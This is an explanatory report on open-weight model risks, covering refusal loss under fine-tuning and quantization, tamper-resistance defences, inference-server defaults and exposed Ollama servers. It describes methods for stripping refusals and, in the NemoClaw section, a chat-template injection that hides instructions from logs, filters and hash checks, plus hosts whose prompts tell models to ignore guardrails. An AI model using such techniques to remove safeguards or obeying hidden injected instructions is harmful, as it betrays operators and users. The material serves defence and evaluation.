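One likely reason is that varied instructions train the model to start helping whatever the request, whereas mathematics answers follow a narrow pattern. But the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same problems in models including Llama-3.1-8B, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. The two teams used different training set-ups and tests, so an operator can't safely assume that a dataset is harmless because it was harmless for somebody else. Even runs that differed only in their random starting point were up to 26 points apart.

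Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that classifies a request from the model's internal numbers, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions at the last token of the user's request. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the numbers for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. In models whose refusals had weakened, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that point. The shift was larger in models that complied more.

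So the information survives, but less of it leads to a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically and adds that this is why refusals can often be recovered. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that refusals can be repaired without teaching the model again what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal stays readable far into an answer if the software reinserts the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Because fine-tuning shifts the signal at those tokens, an operator who used it to check answers would probably have to recalibrate the check after each round of training.

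Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards in models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that these models' compliance with harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The highest figure came from fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful material.

Suppose the surveying firm's contractor fine-tunes Flint on 1,600 questions and answers from the office. The contractor would probably test whether the model quotes notice periods correctly, but might never ask it anything harmful. A short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would reveal a loss. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helps preserve them. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, 500 such examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 31.8% to 19.7%,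 still well above the original 5.5%. RefusalGuard, which limits how much training can disturb the internal patterns behind refusals, preserved more refusals than ordinary LoRA did. An operator can also add filters outside the model's weights.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Those remedies work only if the operator wants to keep the model's refusals. To stop someone who wants to remove them, the developer has to build protection into the weights before release. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text.

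*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for one Llama model by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, even before any attack.

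The defences worked better against weaker attacks. When an attack used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, a method called Booster reduced the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it achieved very little against a full-strength attack. Such defences might therefore protect a careless operator whose dataset contains a few harmful examples, but they don't stop a determined attacker. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though Hossain and colleagues altered models with 32 and 70 billion just as successfully.

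Developers of defences often report better results than outsiders can reproduce. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers claim resistance to thousands or more hostile training examples, but independent testers usually break the best defences within several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

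Removing knowledge from a model gives better protection than training the model to withhold it, because an attacker has to teach the subject from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from unfiltered text, and others from text with most of the biology that could help in making weapons removed. A list of terms first flagged suspect documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. A small classifier then had to read only those documents to restore the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

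The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This resistance was measured with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

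A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies passages in the same way. Circuit breaking blocked such answers at first, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. In the same study, adding false biology to the training text gave no clear benefit over filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other work that filtering suits whole fields of technical knowledge better than general conduct, such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes.

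### What OpenAI did to its own model

A developer can also attack its own model before release to find out what others could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. Extra reinforcement learning reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

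They then made the model as capable as they could in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and gave it a web browser. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model had never refused tasks in that field, and its failures came mostly from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

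OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged that the altered model fell below that level, and OpenAI released the original.

The company was judging a product it wanted to release, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the tests. Their training dataset was small, better tools might have drawn out more ability, and they did not give rival open models the same treatment. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because small increases in capability from one release to the next could add up to a serious danger. The reassuring result also covers only one model from 2025, and open-weight models have become much stronger since.

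gpt-oss also provides a second test of data filtering, with a less encouraging result. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining, yet the model knew about as much biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues had removed nearly every relevant document they could find, which may explain the difference. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to be sure.

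Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems of this kind. Nobody knows how to filter out hacking skills without losing the skills defenders need, or how to stop a model from using dangerous documents once someone supplies them. Evaluators have not agreed on a set of attacks to run, and they have no affordable way to test the thousands of altered models on the hubs. Casper and colleagues knew of only one developer, OpenAI, that had published tests of hostile fine-tuning before releasing a leading open-weight model, though their review draws mostly on work up to 2025. They also leave open whether anyone can make tampering hard enough to make a practical difference.

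### Training spread over the internet

All the large runs described so far depend on fast connections between GPUs. In ordinary training the chips synchronise several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. A home or office connection is far too slow for this. An update for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 24 gigabits, which takes four minutes to send at 100 megabits per second.

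The best-known solution is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each of k sites starts with the same weights θ and trains alone on its own data for, say, 100 steps, which gives it slightly different weights θᵢ. The sites then share only the differences and average them:

θ′ = θ + η × (1/k) Σ (θᵢ − θ)

The constant η sets the size of the shared step, and the full method adds momentum from earlier rounds. All sites then continue from θ′. Sharing once every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold.

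Longer gaps between sharing save more time but let the copies drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight participants and 100-megabit-per-second connections. Sharing every 100 steps kept the chips busy 36% of the time. Sharing every 1,000 steps raised that to 85%, but also increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

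Some newer methods send updates while the chips keep working. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that training across distant sites was more than 20 times faster with one of these methods than with conventional synchronisation. Start-ups are taking different approaches. According to Hugging Face, Prime Intellect gives each participant different data, Pluralis divides the model among participants, and Nous compresses the updates. Compression reduces traffic by 10 to 100 times, and can use the same idea as LoRA, sending two thin matrices instead of a large one.

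Training runs by volunteers and small companies have been modest by the standards of large developers. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²² operations for this run. Marin's run, with 23 billion active parameters per token and 18 trillion tokens, takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴, some forty times as many. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year. It finds that training at the scale of the leading models is technically feasible, but that these groups are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

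Large data centres are easier to regulate because they are few, easy to detect and have known owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, describes how this could change if a large company spread a single training run over many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first. A rule based on the size of a building could miss such a run, but one based on the total computing used for a model would still apply, and the regulator would still know which company to contact.

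A community could also train a model without central control, in which case there may be no single company to inspect or order to stop. Participants can live in different countries, join for a few days and use hardware that looks unremarkable on its own. A regulator could go after whoever coordinates the run or publishes the weights, if such a person exists.

Fine-tuning already needs too little hardware to be covered by rules about large data centres, although a fine-tuner may acquire legal duties in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks were the heaviest that any team had reported at the time, and each took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

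## How inference servers work, and how their settings change what a model does

An operator can change a model's behaviour without training it, by changing the inference server's settings. These settings determine what text the model receives, how precisely the GPU stores the weights, how the software picks each word and whether a tool call leads to any action. Most have defaults, which many operators never check.

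### From request to answer

The surveying firm's question about the soil laboratory reaches vLLM as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A chat template then turns the list into a single string. It puts markers around each message to show its role, lists any tools the model may call, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's developer used the same markers in training, and a model often answers worse without them.

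The model then processes the request's roughly 3,000 tokens at once in a stage called prefill. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to work out how relevant they are, then adds up their values, weighted by relevance. At the end of prefill, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for the next position.

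The server uses these scores to pick the first new token. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server saves them in a key-value cache, and the model only has to process the newest token at each step. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit.

If the request included tools, an output parser then searches the answer for the pattern this model uses to write tool calls. It converts each call into structured data that the application can act on. If the parser misses a call, the application doesn't act on it, even if the call was for the right action.

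### How much memory a conversation takes

The cache needs this much memory for each token:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value. Heads are parts of a layer that each do their own comparison, and the head size is the length of their vectors. For a model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit values, this comes to

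2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

or 144 KiB per token. The firm's 3,000-token question takes up about 420 MiB, and a 100,000-token conversation would take nearly 14 GiB, almost as much as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Early servers wasted much of this memory. An answer's length isn't known in advance, so they reserved one continuous stretch for the longest answer allowed. Suppose a GPU has 45 GiB free for the cache and the server reserves 1.125 GiB per request, enough for 8,192 tokens. The server can then handle 40 requests at once, even if the average request uses only 3,200 tokens.

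PagedAttention, the method vLLM was built on, divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens each. The server gives a request another block only when the request needs one, and keeps a table of where the blocks are. Operating systems manage a computer's memory in much the same way. With this method, the GPU in the example could handle about 100 requests. Requests that begin with the same system prompt can also share the blocks for it.

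Inference servers process many requests together because generation speed is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can read its memory. To produce one token, an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has to read 16 GB of weights. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, which allows roughly 200 tokens a second for a single user. Many newer models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. With batching, the server can read the weights once and produce a token for every request in the batch. With continuous batching, it also updates the batch after every token, so a new request can start as soon as another finishes instead of waiting for the longest answer in the batch.

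Kwon and colleagues introduced PagedAttention in 2023 and reported that vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with the same delay. Other servers have since adopted similar methods, so the figure is a poor guide to how vLLM compares with its rivals today.

### Shared servers and personal machines

Among the servers built for many users, SGLang is known for reusing computation between requests. It arranges saved prompts in a tree, so a request can start from the longest opening it shares with an earlier one. This helps with agents, which send the same long instructions at every step. vLLM now reuses shared openings too.

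llama.cpp can run models on personal machines, using ordinary processors, Apple laptops and gaming GPUs. If a model doesn't fit on the GPU, llama.cpp can split it between the GPU and the computer's main memory. Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, keeps installation simple by choosing the template, context length and sampling settings itself. These choices can change the results without the user noticing.

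*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 programs and services for running open models in January 2026. Forty-four of them had gone six months without a change to their main code.

### Sampling settings and hidden defaults

The server turns the model's scores *z* into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, which the operator or the application sets. Suppose a model faced with a harmful request has two plausible opening tokens, and the one that begins a refusal scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with a refusal 88% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 98%, and at 0 the server always picks the top token. Because safety training mainly affects how an answer begins, as Qi and colleagues found, this setting can matter a great deal. At a temperature of 1, someone who asks ten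 times has a 72% chance of getting at least one answer that doesn't open with a refusal.

To test how much the server itself matters, Pape and colleagues ran five models on five servers with the same 16-bit weights, prompts and GPU, always picking the most likely token. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% with the Transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama. Much of the gap came from two Ollama defaults. One made tokens that had already appeared less likely to be picked, which probably hurts mathematical working because the same numbers recur in it. Turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. The other added an extra start-of-text marker to the finished prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points.

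Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. Computers round after each addition, so servers that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different totals. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks higher, which then changes the rest of the answer. These effects raised some test scores and lowered others, and no server was consistently best. Safety results also varied, with the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) differing by 8.9 points between servers.

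Software above the server can have a similar effect. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in Transformers, with and without LangChain on top. Both setups used the same model in memory, but 16 of 33 scores changed significantly because LangChain put the prompts together differently. An application developer would have little reason to suspect that LangChain could change the results.

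### When the template and parser don't fit the model

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 shows how badly a mismatch can affect an agent. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the model on vLLM using Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests. The model had made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones through Moonshot's API, but it made only 218 valid calls on vLLM.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passed a template only the settings that the template's code listed by name, and Kimi's code didn't list the setting that adds this marker. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. In other cases, vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the template printed the list into the prompt as code. The parser also discarded some usable calls because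 their labels differed slightly from the required format.

Moonshot and the engineer fixed the template problems, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model asked for tools the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a program that blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no such program at the time. So anyone who evaluated Kimi K2 through Moonshot's API was testing the weights together with software that Moonshot had not released with them.

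### Making a model smaller

In a common 4-bit method of quantization, the software divides the weights into groups of 64 and replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q* from 0 to 15:

*w* ≈ *s* × *q* + *b*

Each group of 64 weights has its own 16-bit scale *s* and 16-bit offset *b*, which add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. A "4-bit" model therefore uses 4.5 bits per weight.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size of an 8-billion-parameter model |
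|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 16 GB |
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB |
| Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format | about 5 | about 5 GB |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.5 | 4.5 GB |

A quantized model also generates text faster, because the machine has less data to read for each token. Developers who quantize a model usually check that its answers are still good, but far fewer check whether it still refuses the same requests.

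### Refusals before and after quantization

A quantized model can score well on ordinary tasks yet refuse requests much less often than the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, made with GPTQ, scored 8.5 points higher than the original on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. GPTQ chooses how to round the weights by running sample text through the model. Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of the 11 models made with GPTQ or a similar method called AWQ, while their quality held steady. With Q4_K_M, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in six models.

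Quantization makes some other models more cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit version with 34.8%. But the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it wasn't any better at recognising harm. In another test, Kaya started each answer with a few words of compliance. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B then continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original, while Llama's rate stayed the same. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

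To find the cause, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors from quantization among the weights. The errors were as large as before, but on average they hardly changed the refusal rate. Reversing the sign of every original error reversed the effect, and scaling the errors changed its size roughly in proportion. So refusals depend on exactly how a format rounds each weight, and an operator can't predict how they will change from the number of bits. Q4_K_M left the refusal rates of both Llama and Qwen2.5 unchanged, in line with Kadadekar's results.

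Averages over several models can hide how much quantization changes each one. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a group of small models refused on average 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one Qwen model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

Some servers can also quantize the key-value cache to fit more conversations in memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that a 4-bit cache barely affected Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts (65.3% before, 65.0% after), but a 2-bit cache reduced it to 34.7%. Even at 4 bits, responses to individual prompts could change much more than the overall rate. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only about two points, yet the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused,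 so it must have started refusing nearly as many others.

Most of the models in these studies are small, and several date from 2024 or earlier, so larger and newer models may hold up better. The measurements are also uncertain, because Kaya used another model to judge most answers, and it missed many that Kaya labelled as harmful. Still, the studies all found that the direction and size of the change vary by model and format.

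### Do hosts serve the model they advertise?

Operators who rent a model from a hosting company can't see most of these choices. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 endpoints (a particular host's version of a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models. They collected answers from each endpoint and from Meta's published weights. They then measured the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same token:

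*D* = average *k* within the host's answers + average *k* within the reference answers − 2 × average *k* between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, *D* should be close to zero. It was significantly larger for 11 of the 31 endpoints. Some hosts' answers were further from the original than a completely different model's would have been.

This test can't show why the answers differ, and the reason may be innocent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ran five small models with and without a system prompt, which in the mildest case was a single space. The weights never changed, but Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in 10 of 15 comparisons. Real hosts often make changes of this kind. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and found that 44% reported a different number of input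 tokens than the official template should produce. Nine endpoints each added a fixed number of extra tokens, between 1 and 25, to every prompt.

Wang and colleagues tried to tell models apart by which tool each chose when several would do the same job, because a system prompt rarely changes that preference. Their method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and wrongly reported a difference in one of the 15 comparisons where the models were the same.

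Endpoints on OpenRouter seem rarely to serve a different model from the one they advertise. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 96 endpoints for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they advertised. Of the other four, one matched its model with reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. The last served Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked.

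Differences in settings were far more common. Parikh found that 22 endpoints gave significantly different answers from other hosts of the same model, and 19 charged for more input tokens than other hosts did for the same message. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. A customer who picks the cheapest host could get any of these arrangements. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that price does not predict how accurate a host's version of a model will be.

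Some model developers have started to check hosts themselves. After users complained about poor benchmark scores, Moonshot AI found that many of the low scores came from wrong sampling settings, and that its own API often gave different results from other companies' APIs. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents six tests for hosts, covering sampling settings, image input, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose faults in the cache or heavy quantization. The tests take about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, and Moonshot plans to publish each host's results. Moonshot also sells access to its Kimi models, so it is grading its competitors, but most of the tests are public, so hosts can check their own scores.

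### The NemoClaw flaw

In August 2026, researchers at Oasis Security hid instructions in a chat template where neither the user nor the application would see them. Their target was NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to protect the rest of the computer. NemoClaw can use Ollama to run the agent's model on the same machine. Itach and Luz (2026) explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that NemoClaw opened Ollama to network connections so that the sandbox could reach it. This also switched off one of Ollama's protections, so a malicious web page could take control of the Ollama server when a developer visited the page.

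The researchers first considered changing the system prompt stored with the model, but this would have had little effect because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one. Instead, they changed the template so that it added a sentence to the end of every system message but otherwise worked normally. When OpenClaw sent its usual instructions, Ollama added the sentence while turning the messages into a single string, and the model treated both as coming from the operator.

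Starting a new conversation didn't help, because the template is stored with the model. OpenClaw's logs would show only the messages it had sent, and a filter that checked those messages would find nothing wrong. The weights were unchanged, so their hash would still match the one the developer published. An operator could find the extra sentence by comparing the template with a trusted copy, but few would think to.

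The sandbox offered limited protection because the agent could still access whatever code, accounts and tools its operator had given it. An attacker could, for example, use a hidden instruction to make the agent leave security holes in the code it wrote. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). Luz told the site that Nvidia had fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, but that the Windows version had only a warning.

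### Testing the system people use

A developer's published safety results for a model apply to the weights as the developer ran them, with a particular precision, template, system prompt, sampling method and server. The surveying firm's contractor might run a 4-bit version of Flint on another server, with a system prompt about contracts. Nobody has tested that combination. It may be safer than the original, as 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B was in one respect, or it may refuse much less.

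The contractor can find out by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to the original model and to the office system, through the firm's own application. The useful figure is how many answers change in each direction. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit version turned down 54 of the 400 requests that the original had fulfilled, and fulfilled 13 that the original had not:

(54 − 13) / 400 = 10.3 percentage points

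Some answers will change in any such comparison. In Kaya's forced-start test, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit models, whose overall rates stayed about the same. A short test can therefore mislead, because with 50 prompts the same rates would give about seven changes one way and two the other, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance nearly one time in five.

The contractor would also have to repeat the test after changing the model file, the template or the server software, and vLLM alone has a new version every two weeks. A firm that rents its model may not know when something has changed. Moonshot's six tests would help it choose a host that runs Kimi competently, but none of them measures refusals.

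## Inference servers left open to the internet

Another server setting determines who can send requests. If an operator gets it wrong, strangers can run the model at the owner's expense, add or delete models, and in some cases break into the machine.

### How a private server becomes public

A program that answers requests over a network listens at a particular address and port (a number that shows which program a message is for). After an ordinary installation, Ollama listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses to refer to itself. Only programs on the same machine can connect, so articles that describe Ollama as open to the internet by default are wrong. However, Ollama doesn't ask for a password or key, so if someone changes the address to one that other computers can reach, anyone who can connect can use it.

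When operators change the address Ollama listens on, it is usually to reach the model from a second computer. They set it to 0.0.0.0, and Ollama then accepts connections from every network the machine is on. An office router that blocks outside connections limits this access to colleagues, but if the machine is a rented server with a public address, anyone on the internet can connect.

An operator can also open the server by accident. NemoClaw changed Ollama's address on the user's behalf, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, can have a similar effect. The German site KIberblick explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) that the example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the port reachable from other machines. The common Linux firewall tool ufw doesn't block this access, because Docker routes traffic around ufw's rules.

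Ollama users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023. In September 2024 Ollama's founder rejected a contributor's working code for one and advised operators to put a proxy in front of the server. A proxy is a separate program that can check a password before passing a request on. The founder later said that organisations handle logins in different ways and that existing proxies can deal with them. The scanning service LeakIX, in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), calls this negligence, arguing that most people who run Ollama will never set up a proxy.

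LeakIX compares Ollama with the databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, whose developers tightened their defaults only after waves of attacks. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Since 2016, Redis has refused outside connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. Ollama's maintainers could do the same without choosing a login system, so the founder's objection hardly applies to that change.

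### Ten months of scans

Open servers are easy to find. A scanner sends a short message to each of the internet's roughly four billion IPv4 addresses and asks any Ollama server that responds for its list of models. The most detailed study of such scans is *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLABS produced with the scanning company Censys. It covers 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

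Most of those hosts were not open for long. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while the 36% that appeared only once accounted for less than 1%. The frequent 13%, about 23,000 hosts, averaged some 240 observations each, which would fit roughly one scan a day. If so, the number of open servers on a typical day was about

7,230,000 / 293 ≈ 24,700

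or a seventh of the headline figure. Some of the 175,108 may also be the same machine counted twice, because home internet providers often give customers new addresses.

The models on these servers were similar. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, and 48% of hosts had a model in the Q4_K_M format. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Just over 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls. SentinelLABS infers from this that the servers can run code and reach other systems, and rates it the most serious risk in the study. That probably overstates the danger, because the application that sent a request carries out any tool calls. A stranger who connects to Ollama therefore supplies their own tools and gets the calls back. The owner's tools are at risk if the stranger can also reach the owner's application or tamper with the model it uses. The same is true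 of company documents, which are normally kept in a separate database.

At least 201 hosts had standard system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety guardrails. The true number must be higher, since the researchers could see only some of the prompts. Operators who want an unrestricted model can also download one already trained not to refuse.

Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of hosts had no clear network classification, which makes their owners hard to trace. Many others were on home connections, where no hosting company can switch off the machine. Rules for AI services usually assume that one company runs the service and can answer for it, even if it has many suppliers. With open servers, thousands of separate operators are responsible, but nearly all of them depend on a few model families from a few developers. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" and concludes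 that these developers' release decisions matter a great deal, and that somebody needs to watch for misuse after release and coordinate the response.

The description fits the data, but a model's developer can't close a port on somebody else's server. Ollama's maintainers have more influence, because they choose the defaults for every new installation. Hosting companies also have some influence, because they can contact or disconnect their customers. Four of them (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) hosted a third of the 12,269 open servers that LeakIX found in February 2026. The newsletter insecurestack argues in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that such companies promote rented GPUs for running models without properly explaining the risks.

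### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from 7,675 to over 300,000. The lowest comes from a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026. The highest, from CSO Online (2026), exceeds even SentinelLABS's 293-day total and is hard to reconcile with the other counts.

Much of the difference between these counts comes from the length of the studies, since SentinelLABS counted every host open at any time in ten months and Rapid7 counted those open on a single day. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that 25,000 to 30,000 hosts were open on 11 May 2026, based on two search engines for internet-connected machines. That is close to the daily average implied by SentinelLABS's figures.

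Researchers also differ in what they count as a server. Censys' earlier study, *Ollama Drama*, identified 10,600 servers with high confidence, but only 1,500 answered either of two test questions. More than a quarter were not on Ollama's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.

Some apparent servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record what intruders do. A scanner can expose a crude decoy by requesting a page that no real server has, because the decoy may answer anyway. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 advises leaving likely decoys out of such counts, which may partly explain its low total. However, a strict filter can also remove real servers.

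| Count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| CyberDesserts | 11 May 2026 | Ollama servers in two search engines | 25,000–30,000 |
| Rapid7, via KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

The one-day counts used different methods, so they don't show whether the number of open Ollama servers is rising or falling. Censys has measured growth with a consistent method, but for a much wider range of software. It found that the number of addresses with AI software visible from the internet rose by 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The count covers 44 products, and the automation tool n8n alone accounts for 113,926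 of the addresses. A preview from Censys (2026) gave higher totals, about 183,000 and 294,000, but nearly the same growth.

A September count by the company Mysterium VPN suggests that most AI software visible from the internet doesn't require a password. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of the 36,769 AI endpoints in the count had a login gate.

### What strangers do with an open server

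Rapid7 also read the list of models on each server it found. Anyone who downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server adds an entry to this list, and 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) had entries that appeared to come from outsiders. The most common kind, found on 3,091 servers, was a marker whose name suggested a test and sometimes included the server's own address. Another 1,817 servers had models from bare IP addresses. When a server fetches a model from such an address, whoever controls the address learns that the server accepts commands and can make outside connections.

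On 55 servers, the names contained coded paths to files such as password lists and cloud settings. Rapid7 only read the lists of names, so it doesn't know whether anyone obtained the files. The 54.8% is therefore the share of servers that strangers had apparently altered, in most cases perhaps only to test them. Strangers who only use a model leave no entry, and careful ones who add an entry can delete it. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners of those servers had probably not looked at their lists for months.

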